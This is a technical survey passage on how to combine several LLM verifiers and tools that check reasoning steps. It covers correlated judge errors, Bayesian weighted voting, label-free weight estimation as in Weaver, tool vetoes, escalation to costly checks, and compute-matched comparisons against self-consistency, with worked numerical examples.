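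Kuai and colleagues tried to predict which judges would be too generous to which models. For 18 models from six families, they estimated how often each pair should fail the same question, given how many of the other models failed it. They then averaged how far the actual joint failures exceeded this estimate, giving more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. Three of the models also served as judges. The higher this average was for a judge and a model, the less reliable the judge's approvals of that model's answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on general questions and 0.44 on the MATH-500 maths set. Ordinary error correlation was a much weaker predictor (0.06 and 0.19).

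The maths result depends heavily on the extra weight given to easy questions. It falls to 0.03 without that weight and to 0.28 when the weight is somewhat stronger. The practical gain was also small. Giving less weight to judges that resembled each other or the solver raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%.

### Evidence from proofs

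Few studies measure error correlation on proofs or single steps, but the grades that Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues collected for whole proofs provide an estimate. Nemotron's grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with Gemini's, higher than either had with the human marks (0.73 to 0.77), although Mahdavi and colleagues describe Nemotron and the Gemini models as decorrelated judges.

The standard formula for partial correlation removes the part of this agreement that the human marks account for:

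(0.80 − 0.73 × 0.77) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.55

If all these figures describe the same proofs, the two models' grades still have a correlation of roughly 0.55 after controlling for the human grade, which is higher than in Kohli's panel. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes by the human graders, which would look like errors the models share. The estimate is based on 90 proofs and rounded figures, but it gives no reason to think that graders of proofs are more independent than judges of sentences.

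### What two checks have in common

Correlation figures are measured on particular models and tasks, so for a new combination of checks, it helps to ask which sources of error the checks share.

| Pair of checks | What they share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one judge | Model, prompt and text | Sampling noise |
| A plain judge and the same model with a rubric | Model and text | What the instructions draw attention to |
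| Judges from two developers | Text, and probably much of the training data | Model and training method |
| A judge and a program that the same model writes | The reading of the step and the choice of what to test | The calculation |
| A judge and a Lean proof of another model's translation | Possibly a misreading of the step | The translation and the inference |

Han works out what sharing everything but the sampling noise means for repeated runs. Let α be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular faulty step. It varies from step to step, and the correlation between two runs on faulty steps is

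variance of α / (mean of α × (1 − mean of α))

If every error is equally easy to catch, α is the same for all of them and the correlation is zero. In the earlier example, the check always misses half of the errors and catches each of the others 60% of the time, so α is 1 for the first half and 0.4 for the second. The correlation is then 0.09 / 0.21, or about 0.43. Running the check twice on a set of steps known to be faulty is enough to estimate this correlation.

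The error from assuming independence grows with every run. Han considers a verifier that accepts all sound answers and 30% of faulty ones, applied to equal numbers of each. If the runs were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five runs would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% are correct, so wrong answers are about twenty times as common among those that pass. The first run removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the faulty answers left for later runs are mostly ones that the verifier tends to accept.

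A rubric changes what a model checks for without changing what it can detect. The correlations in *SynthAVE* are consistent with this, since changing the prompt adds little independence compared with changing the model family.

A tool can remove the shared calculation, but a different kind of verifier doesn't necessarily make different errors. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports that, on one set of coding tasks, partial test execution was at least as correlated with the judges as the judges were with each other. A language model that writes a check can also carry its own misreading of the task into it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, left out those whose faults were easy to expose, and then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults,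 compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

The order of work affects how independent a tool check is. In the quiz-score example, a model could write its program from the list in the original problem before seeing the solution's total of 570. A model that reads the solution first may copy its shortened list into the program, which will confirm the wrong total. Hiding the solution is not enough, though, because even the tests written without seeing the code missed three quarters of the faults.

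### Why disagreement is not enough

Low agreement between two verifiers can reflect noise rather than useful independence. Suppose a judge detects 70% of faulty steps and rejects 5% of sound ones, and a second verifier rejects 10% of all steps at random. The second verifier's errors are independent of the judge's, but its verdicts carry no information about whether a step is sound. Under the any-reject rule, adding it raises detection from 70% to 73% but nearly triples the false alarm rate, from 5% to 14.5%.

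Two competent verifiers should agree more often than chance, because both respond to whether the step is sound. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half of the steps are faulty, two conditionally independent judges with the error rates above have a kappa of 0.45. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas near zero for two pairs of open models. Kappas this low are therefore no sign of useful independence, particularly since these models accepted around nine in ten of the proofs.

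Verifiers can also disagree because one is stricter. Suppose verifier A catches 70% of faulty steps and verifier B catches 35%, all of which A also catches. On faulty steps, they disagree 35% of the time and their errors have a correlation of only 0.48, yet adding B to A catches no more of these steps under the any-reject rule. A verifier may be too weak for its independence to matter. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong model's errors are subtle, so even a verifier with uncorrelated errors catches fewer of them.

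With three or more verifiers, no figure based on pairs can settle the matter. Suppose three verifiers each miss half of the faulty steps, and any two of them both miss a quarter, exactly as if they were independent. The formula gives three effective votes. But the faulty steps could fall into four equal groups in either of these ways:

| | Group 1 | Groups 2 to 4 | Caught by any-reject | Caught by majority |
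|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | All three miss it | Exactly one misses each, a different one each time | 75% | 75% |
| No shared blind spot | All three catch it | Exactly two miss each, a different pair each time | 100% | 25% |

Chen proves that, in general, pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, and shows that this matters in practice. On MATH-500, all 67 models he tested gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of questions. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 questions, but Chen found a similar excess on harder maths problems and on programming tasks.

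The question format also affected how often all the models failed on the same question. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, every model got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers, but almost none when they could choose from a list. These errors came from solving problems rather than checking steps, but a verifier often has to solve part of the problem to see that a step is wrong.

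A more useful test of a second verifier is to run it on the steps the first one accepts, and measure how many of the remaining errors it catches and how many sound steps it rejects. In the example of A and B, A misses 30 out of 100 faulty steps. If B's errors were independent of A's, B would catch about ten of those 30, but in the nested case it catches none. The test needs a large set of labelled steps, because a good first verifier misses few errors. On Hard2Verify, a judge that detects 80% of the 780 faulty steps would miss 156, which is enough to distinguish the two cases.

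## How should conflicting verdicts be combined?

Combining verdicts involves two separate tasks. The first is to turn several verdicts on a single step into one, for example when a judge accepts a step that a program rejects. The second is to turn the verdicts on all the steps into a verdict on the whole solution.

One bad step can ruin an argument, so the obvious rule is to reject a solution if any step fails. However, this rule wrongly rejects a larger share of sound solutions as they get longer. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, independently from step to step, the rule rejects 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46% of sound 20-step solutions. To reject fewer than 5% of them, the verifier would have to wrongly reject below about 0.26% of sound steps.

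With several checks per step, the order of the two tasks matters a lot. Suppose three independent checks, each with that 3% false alarm rate, examine all 20 steps of a sound solution:

- If a single rejection among the 60 verdicts is enough, the rule rejects 84% of sound solutions.
- If each check first gives a verdict on the whole solution and the majority of the three decides, the rule rejects 43%.
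- If the majority decides on each step first, and one failed step then sinks the solution, the rule rejects 5%.

When two checks wrongly reject the same solution, they have usually flagged different steps. Voting on each step avoids counting this as agreement, as voting on whole solutions would. This advantage shrinks if the checks tend to flag the same correct steps.

### From step scores to a solution score

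A PRM gives each step a score instead of a verdict, so there are more ways to combine the steps into an assessment of the whole solution. The table applies four of them to invented scores.

| Step scores | Lowest | Product | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 19 steps at 0.97, one at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 3 steps at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

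A single bad step barely lowers the average step score of a long solution. The geometric mean, which is the product of the scores adjusted for length, has almost the same problem. In a 20-step solution, even one score of 0.01 would lower it only to 0.77. *Grounding the Score* (2026) ranks solutions by the geometric mean because it is sensitive to any low score, but that is true only of short solutions.

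If the scores are independent probabilities that each step is sound, their product is the probability that all the steps are sound. The product therefore penalises length: 20 steps at 0.97 score about 0.54, barely more than the 0.51 for three steps at 0.80. Taking the lowest score doesn't penalise length directly, but a noisy verifier is more likely to produce at least one low score by accident when the solution is long.

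Taking the lowest score is a common way to combine verdicts. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that it beat both kinds of average by a large margin when scoring whether steps were valid. When scoring whether steps were redundant, averaging worked slightly better than taking the most extreme score, perhaps because those scores were noisier. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the average slightly better than the lowest score for selecting solutions, but kept the lowest because a single error invalidates a proof.

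The best choice also depends on what the PRM learned to predict. PRMs trained with Math-Shepherd's method estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that multiplying these estimates makes no sense, because each already accounts for the rest of the solution. The last step's score worked much better for these PRMs. For PRMs trained on labels from people or LLM judges, the product and the lowest score worked better than the last score. This difference explains an apparent contradiction in earlier work. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found the last score best, but its PRM was trained on estimates of future success. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found the last score poor for PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on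 Math-Shepherd's labels.

These comparisons mostly measure how often the selected solution has the right final answer. The last score may be the best way to pick answers with a PRM that predicts success, but it doesn't measure whether the argument is sound.

If only the final answer matters, the scores can also weight a vote. *SCAN* (2025) scores each solution by its lowest step score, adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that share an answer and score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would outweigh a single solution that scores 0.9 and has a different answer. This vote selected the right answer more often than taking the highest-scoring solution. It is self-consistency with weights, so it doesn't work for proofs.

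### A weighted vote from Bayes' theorem

To combine verdicts on a single step, it helps to ask how probable each verdict is if the step is sound and how probable it is if the step is faulty. Bayes' theorem says

P(sound | verdicts) = P(verdicts | sound) · P(sound) / P(verdicts)

The same formula holds for "faulty". Dividing one by the other removes P(verdicts) and leaves odds. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, each contributes its own factor:

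odds after = odds before × [P(verdict 1 | sound) / P(verdict 1 | faulty)] × [P(verdict 2 | sound) / P(verdict 2 | faulty)] × …

Suppose 80% of steps are sound, so the odds that a given step is sound start at 0.8/0.2 = 4. A judge accepts 90% of sound steps and 40% of faulty ones. A tool rejects 5% of sound steps and 80% of faulty ones. If the judge accepts the step, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If the tool then rejects it, the odds fall by a factor of 0.8/0.05 = 16. The final odds are 4 × 2.25 / 16 = 0.5625, a probability of 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36 that the step is sound.

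| Judge | Tool | Probability that the step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 0.98 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 0.76 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 0.36 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0.04 |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the rule becomes a weighted vote. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the weight of each verifier. With S for its acceptance rate on sound items and D for its detection rate, it is

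w = log [ S · D / ((1 − S)(1 − D)) ]

The judge in the example has a weight of 2.6, and the tool has a weight of 4.3. A verifier that accepts sound and faulty steps at the same rate has a weight of zero, so its vote does not affect the combined verdict.

If a false acceptance is c times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to accept a step when its probability of being correct is above c/(c + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the combined verdict in the table always matches the tool's. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and the rule accepts a step only if both checks do. In this example, Bayes' theorem therefore leads to the any-reject rule when false acceptances are much worse than false alarms.

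The starting probability matters too. If only half of the steps are sound, as might happen on hard problems, a step that the tool accepts and the judge rejects has a 44% chance of being sound instead of 76%. If 95% are sound, a step that the judge accepts and the tool rejects has a 73% chance of being sound, so it is right to overrule the tool if accepting an unsound step is as bad as rejecting a sound one.

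The error rates must also match the kind of step being checked. A tool that catches 80% of arithmetic errors catches none of the errors in steps like step 2 if it only confirms the 31 values. It is then equally likely to accept the step whether or not the generalisation is valid, so the factor should be 1. A crash should also have a factor of 1, unless the tool crashes more often on valid steps than on invalid ones, or the reverse.

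### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the example also includes a second judge, which is the same model with the same prompt and always gives the same verdict. Its acceptance adds no information about the step, but a rule that counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.5625 to 1.27, which raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.56. The rule now accepts the step if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a step are equally bad.

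The right factor for a second verdict takes the first one as given. For two acceptances, it is

P(B accepts | sound, A accepts) / P(B accepts | faulty, A accepts)

If B is an exact copy of A, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is also 1. If B is partly independent, the factor is between 1 and its value for a fully independent judge. For example, if B accepts 92% of the sound steps that A accepted and 70% of the faulty ones, the factor is 1.31, and the probability that the step is sound rises from 0.36 to about 0.43.

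Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which the independence assumption makes the weighted rule badly wrong. Three judges choose between two equally common classes, and the rule uses each judge's exact error rates. One judge votes for class 0 and two vote for class 1. The rule puts the probability of class 1 at 96.8%, but the true probability is 3.8%. Those two judges rarely both vote for class 1, and when they do, the item is nearly always in class 0, a pattern that their separate error rates don't capture. The case shows how wrong the rule can be, but it is artificial because two of the judges are wrong more often than right, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

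To fix this, they add a term for each pair of judges to the model of the votes. They tested it on three tasks with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of items that each rule classified correctly.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted, assuming independence | Weighted, with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80 | 82 | 90 |
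| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 79 |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60 | 61 | 68 |

Weights alone added one to three points, and the pair terms added another seven or eight. This is more encouraging than Kohli's result, where more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap to an independent panel. However, none of these tasks involves checking a chain of reasoning, and the comparison does not include the best single judge. Pair terms also need a lot of data, because six judges form 15 pairs but 33 form 528, and the most flexible version of the model estimates each pair separately for each class.

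### Learning the weights without labels

Setting the weights requires knowing each verifier's error rate. Anyone with a large set of labelled steps can count how often each verifier is wrong, but such labels are expensive. Weak supervision is a family of statistical methods that estimate error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene proposed an early version in 1979, and Snorkel, a system from 2017, popularized the approach for labelling training data. *CARE* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied it to LLM judges by treating each model or prompt as a noisy source of labels.

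This is possible because accurate verifiers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose each verifier is right equally often on sound and faulty items, and their errors are independent. Let m be a verifier's accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so that m = 2 × accuracy − 1. Two verifiers then agree on a share (1 + m₁m₂)/2 of items. If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So

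m(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

and m(A) is 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Nobody had to label an item.

The agreement rates would be the same if the three verifiers had accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. A more serious problem is that the method treats agreement caused by a shared blind spot as evidence of accuracy. If C is replaced by a copy of B, the two agree on every item, and the calculation gives both an accuracy of 100%. The estimate for A falls from 90% to 74%, so the best verifier of the three gets the lowest weight.

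### How Weaver combines 33 verifiers

The best-known application to verifiers is Weaver, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built to pick the best of many answers to a question. It judges whole answers, not steps, although some of its verifiers are PRMs. It works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 open reward models and LLM judges score every answer.
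2. The system puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and converts them to accept or reject votes. It sets the cut-off using true labels for about 1% of the questions, which can mean as few as five to ten questions.
3. It removes verifiers that accept or reject almost everything, unless the dataset is so easy or so hard that this might be right.
4. It estimates each remaining verifier's error rates from how often pairs of verifiers agree, assuming that their errors are conditionally independent.
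5. It uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the most probable one.

Finally, the team trained a small model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores without running the 33 verifiers on each new answer.

The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks: MATH500, GPQA Diamond (science questions), MMLU College and MMLU Pro (both exam questions).

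| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Unweighted ensemble of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection from the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver scored one percentage point higher than a single answer from o3-mini (86.7%), a much stronger reasoning model of the time. Its biggest gain over picking the most common answer was on GPQA Diamond, from 47.4% to 72.1%.

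Weaver's large advantage over the unweighted ensemble may come mostly from the choice of verifiers rather than the weights. The ten models in that ensemble were the best on RewardBench, which tests reward models mainly on chatbot responses. In the experiments with the small model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a different unweighted ensemble that averages about 85.3% on the same benchmarks, against 87.9% for Weaver, so the weights may account for only two or three points.

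The single-model baseline has the same weakness. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the true answers to find the best reward model for each benchmark. The best one on MATH500 scored 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver's 93.4%. Weaver stayed well ahead on MMLU Pro and on GPQA Diamond, where the best reward model scored 58.4% and the best judge 61.1%. A developer may not have the labels needed to pick a model this way, but the results show that a ranking from another task is a poor guide to the best single verifier.

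Combining different models also helped more than scoring repeatedly with one model. On MATH500, GPQA and MMLU Pro, the best reward model averaged 78.2%. Running it five times with different prompts gave 77.0%, while combining the five best reward models gave 82.3%. LLM judges showed the same pattern.

### What Weaver needs in order to work

Weaver depends on a small number of labels. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every reward model, its average was 79.0%. With labels for 1% of the questions, the average was 84.5% in one table and 87.5% in another, and labelling more than 5% brought no further gain. Dropping verifiers with very high or very low acceptance rates mattered about as much, raising the average from 79.4% to 85.2%.

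Learning the weights directly from the same few labels works much worse. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit such weights, scored only 70.5% on MATH500 with labels for 1% of the data. With all the labels, it scored 97.2% using the original scores and 93.1% using votes. So agreement patterns are a good substitute when labels are scarce, but when labels are plentiful, it is better to fit the weights to them and keep the original scores.

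The appendix also describes a version that groups questions by difficulty and estimates separate error rates for each group. The groups come from the share of Llama's answers that are correct, so this version, which the paper calls an "oracle setting", needs the true labels of every question. The main result of 87.7% probably doesn't use the grouping, because one table lists it under "no clusters", although another table gives 85.8% without grouping. A search over groupings and cut-offs raised the average to 88.7%. It raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8% for a smaller system, in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no verifier was larger than about 8 billion parameters.

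The assumption of independence is harder to assess. The paper reports an average correlation of only about 0.03 between the scores of different verifiers, but this doesn't show that their errors are independent. Two verifiers with independent errors, each right 70% of the time on a balanced set, would have a correlation of about 0.16 because both respond to whether an answer is correct. A figure near zero suggests that many of the raw scores contain little information. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

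*Weaver*, a shorter account of the project by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that single verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Their joint verdict was right 91% of the time when more than 20 agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly. This supports the basic idea of combining weak verifiers, but large majorities were still wrong on about one answer in eleven.

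The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. But it was trained on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested on the remaining 20%. When it was trained on only 20%, its average accuracy fell from 86.0% to about 75%. It would probably need retraining for each new kind of question.

### When a tool should have a veto

A veto lets one check reject a step regardless of the other checks' results. By Bayes' theorem, this is right when the check almost never rejects a sound step, because its rejection then multiplies the odds that the step is sound by nearly zero. The factorisation 1681 = 41² provides such a rejection for step 3 of the f(n) example, so that step should be rejected however many judges approve it.

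The tool's rejections in the worked example are not certain enough to justify a veto on their own. Even when 80% of steps are sound, more than a third of the steps that the tool rejects and the judge accepts are sound. A veto might still be sensible because false acceptances are harmful.

*CORE* (2026), which concerns search through possible solutions, makes a similar distinction. Exact checkers, such as logic solvers and type checkers, may rule out an option permanently. A language model's objection may do so only if a sound checker confirms it. Otherwise the objection can only guide the search, and it should expire or need confirmation, because a wrong veto can remove the only path to a solution.

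It may be best to let some tools override other verifiers only when they reject a step, and others only when they accept one. A loop that finds a counterexample should be able to reject a general claim, but a loop that finds none shouldn't be able to approve it. Lean should be able to approve a step by proving it, but not to reject one because the search for a proof failed, which is only weak evidence against the step.

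### Spending a check only on close votes

A check is wasted on a step if its result can't change the decision. Shu works this out for a panel in which a tool replaces one judge. Replacing one vote changes the count by at most one, so with seven judges it can change the outcome only if the vote was 4 to 3.

Shu tested this on 3,241 programs that seven models wrote for 463 coding problems. Seven other models judged each program, and the tool ran about 20% of the problem's tests. The vote was 4 to 3 on 16.2% of the programs, and the panel was right on only 62.1% of those. The table compares several ways of using the tests.

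| Rule | Programs tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0% | 82.44% |
| Tests replace a random judge on close votes | 16.2% | 84.26% |
| Tests replace a judge from the majority on close votes | 16.2% | 85.62% |
| Best judge alone | 0% | 87.16% |
| Tests alone | 100% | 87.60% |

Replacing a random judge on every program also gave 84.26%, which follows from the arithmetic. Replacing a judge from the majority did better because the test result then decides every close vote. This is equivalent to giving the tests two votes on every program, which fits the Bayesian view that a more reliable check should get more weight.

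But the tests alone and the best judge both did better still. The panel made 569 errors, and 370 of them were on votes that were not close, where a single replacement could not change the outcome. The panel was also weak to begin with. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, accepting every program would have scored only two points less than the panel.

The tests also had a built-in advantage because they were a subset of the tests that defined whether a program was correct, so they could never reject a correct one. All their errors were false acceptances, and their 87.60% accuracy implies that they caught only about 37% of the faulty programs. A different tool could easily accept faulty programs and also reject correct ones. In this setting, a failed test should clearly have vetoed a program. Adding this rule to the best judge could only have raised its accuracy, but Shu's comparison doesn't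 include it. Skipping test runs to save time wasn't worthwhile here, because a run took 49 milliseconds and a judge took 5.7 seconds.

Selective checking makes more sense when the extra check is expensive, such as a human review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap verifier that returns a score and an expensive one assumed to be always right. If the score is the correct probability that an item is sound, the best rule accepts items above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to the expensive verifier.

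Suppose a costly check has a loss of 1, a false acceptance 10 and a false alarm 4. If p is the probability that a step is correct, accepting it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4p. Both exceed 1 when p is between 0.25 and 0.9, so the rule sends those steps to the costly check. In the earlier example of the judge and the tool, only the two cases where they disagree fall in this range, with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.76. Double counting can defeat the rule. If someone adds four more copies of the judge and treats them as independent, the probability for a step that the judge accepts and the tool rejects rises from 0.36 to 0.94, and the rule accepts the step without a costly check.

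Scores are rarely correct probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in. It occasionally runs the more reliable check, at random, on items that it would otherwise accept or reject with confidence. Without these random checks, it could not detect errors in its confident decisions.

In one of their experiments, a language model fills in a small Sudoku one digit at a time, and each digit is a step that a verifier can accept or reject.

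| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Selective, loose error limits | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Selective, strict error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Costly check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The strict version lost about one point and avoided 46% of the resource-intensive checks. The saving was smaller on whole answers to the hardest problems in the MATH set, where accuracy was 60% with two of these checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8. The lightweight scores were less decisive there, so more of them fell between the thresholds.

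### The rules on the same 1,000 steps

The following calculation compares the rules using the judge and the tool from the earlier example on 800 sound and 200 faulty steps, plus a second judge with the same error rates as the first. The first pair of columns assumes that the two judges' errors are independent, and the second pair assumes that the second judge is a copy of the first. The weighted vote treats the errors as independent in both cases. It accepts a step if its probability of being sound is above 0.8, which is the right threshold if a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false alarm.

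| Rule | Faulty steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | Faulty steps accepted (copy) | Sound steps rejected (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority of three | 51 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Weighted vote | 26 | 48 | 16 | 116 |
| Any-reject | 6 | 184 | 16 | 116 |
| Costly check on any disagreement | 6 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Adding a copy of the judge hurts equal voting the most. The two identical judges always outvote the tool, so the panel does exactly as well as one judge and much worse than the tool alone.

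The weighted vote gives the same verdicts here as a majority vote with a tool veto, which is much simpler to set up. The two methods would differ on easier steps. If 95% of the steps were sound, the weighted vote would accept a step the tool rejected whenever two independent judges accepted it, while the veto would still discard that step even though it is probably sound.

The extra check gives the best results but needs 320 calls per 1,000 steps with independent judges and 200 with the copy. The copy creates fewer disagreements, which reduces the number of calls but also lets through 16 faulty steps instead of 6. All three initial checks accept those steps, so none of these ways of counting the votes can find them. Randomly checking some unanimous verdicts, as Kiyani and colleagues do, would at least show how common such steps are.

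## Does a combination beat the best single verifier at equal cost?

Three checks on a step cost more than one. That money could instead pay for a stronger judge, a longer analysis by the same judge, or more attempts at the problem. A combination is worth its cost only if it outperforms these alternatives, and most published comparisons leave out at least one of them.

### What a fair comparison needs

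The baseline should be the best single verifier, not the average one. If three judges are right on 70%, 75% and 90% of steps, a panel that is right on 85% beats their average but does worse than the third judge alone. Researchers should choose the best judge using data other than the test set.

Both sides need the same compute, including the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple way to count it. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

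C = S(1 + λV)

In the main experiment, a check takes twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), and each solution gets up to 32 checks (V = 32). A solution with 32 checks therefore takes as much compute as 65 solutions without checks, so comparing the two methods at the same number of solutions gives the one with the verifier 65 times the compute.

If a verifier may decline to answer, the comparison should also hold constant its coverage, the share of questions it answers. Otherwise the verifier can raise its precision, the share of its answers that are right, just by skipping hard questions.

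Finally, the test should include self-consistency wherever there are final answers to compare. It needs no verifier, yet it is hard to beat.

### More solutions or more checks?

Singhi and colleagues used the same model to write solutions and check them. They compared choosing the solution with the best average verdict with taking a plain vote over more solutions.

| Model | Problems | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over the best voting result |
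|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking is worthwhile mainly when extra votes no longer help. The smaller gains are uncertain because the MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems. Checking helped most on hard problems, where it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

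As the compute budget C grew, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split is therefore 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. Training the verifier saved more compute than adding checks did. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B needed up to 16 times less compute than the prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

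The value of checking also depends on which model wrote the solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025, check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Solutions by weak models often contain contradictions, while a strong model that misses a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake.

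Harder problems mainly made the verifiers reject more correct answers. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves for comparison, and in the hard group, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution. The rate at which verifiers caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. On ProcessBench, however, it fell on the harder sets, perhaps because verifiers must also identify the exact faulty step.

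Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B helped much as a verifier on the easiest problems, the hardest problems or solutions by strong models, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B in these cases. Tests with weak solvers therefore probably overstate how much any verifier, single or combined, would help a frontier model.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen et al., 2025) adjusts how often the verifier checks during a search, instead of always checking each step or only the finished solution. This gained up to 3.6% over checking only finished solutions and cut compute by more than half.

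### Adding a cheap score to the vote

A small model that outputs only a score uses far less compute than one that writes an analysis. *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling* combines such a score with the number of solutions that reach each answer. With four solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model from early 2025, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68.2% to 79.7%. Voting alone (self-consistency) accounts for 9.3 of those 11.5 points. Adding the score contributed the other 2.2 points and increased compute by only 0.5%.

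Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more fully with the same solver in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score whole solutions, then compared several ways of choosing among 32 of them.

| Choice among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
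| Most common answer | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Answer with the highest total score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score minus a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The last method gives an answer that n of the N solutions reach the value

average score − 0.5 · ln N / (n + 1)

Suppose three of four solutions reach one answer with an average score of 0.5, and the fourth reaches another. The first answer gets 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33. The second answer wins if the fourth solution scores 0.8, which gives 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, but loses if it scores 0.6, which gives 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. Montgomery and colleagues call this method "pessimistic verification", but it is different from the any-reject rule of the same name.

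Scoring the solutions added 2% to the compute used to write them, while a single written check of each solution by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, added more than 150%. At equal compute, combining the scores with answer counts did better than combining Heimdall's checks with answer counts, until the budget passed roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. The largest lead was 15.3%, at a budget of 13.8 minutes per problem. The advantage over plain voting is less certain, because each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem on average.

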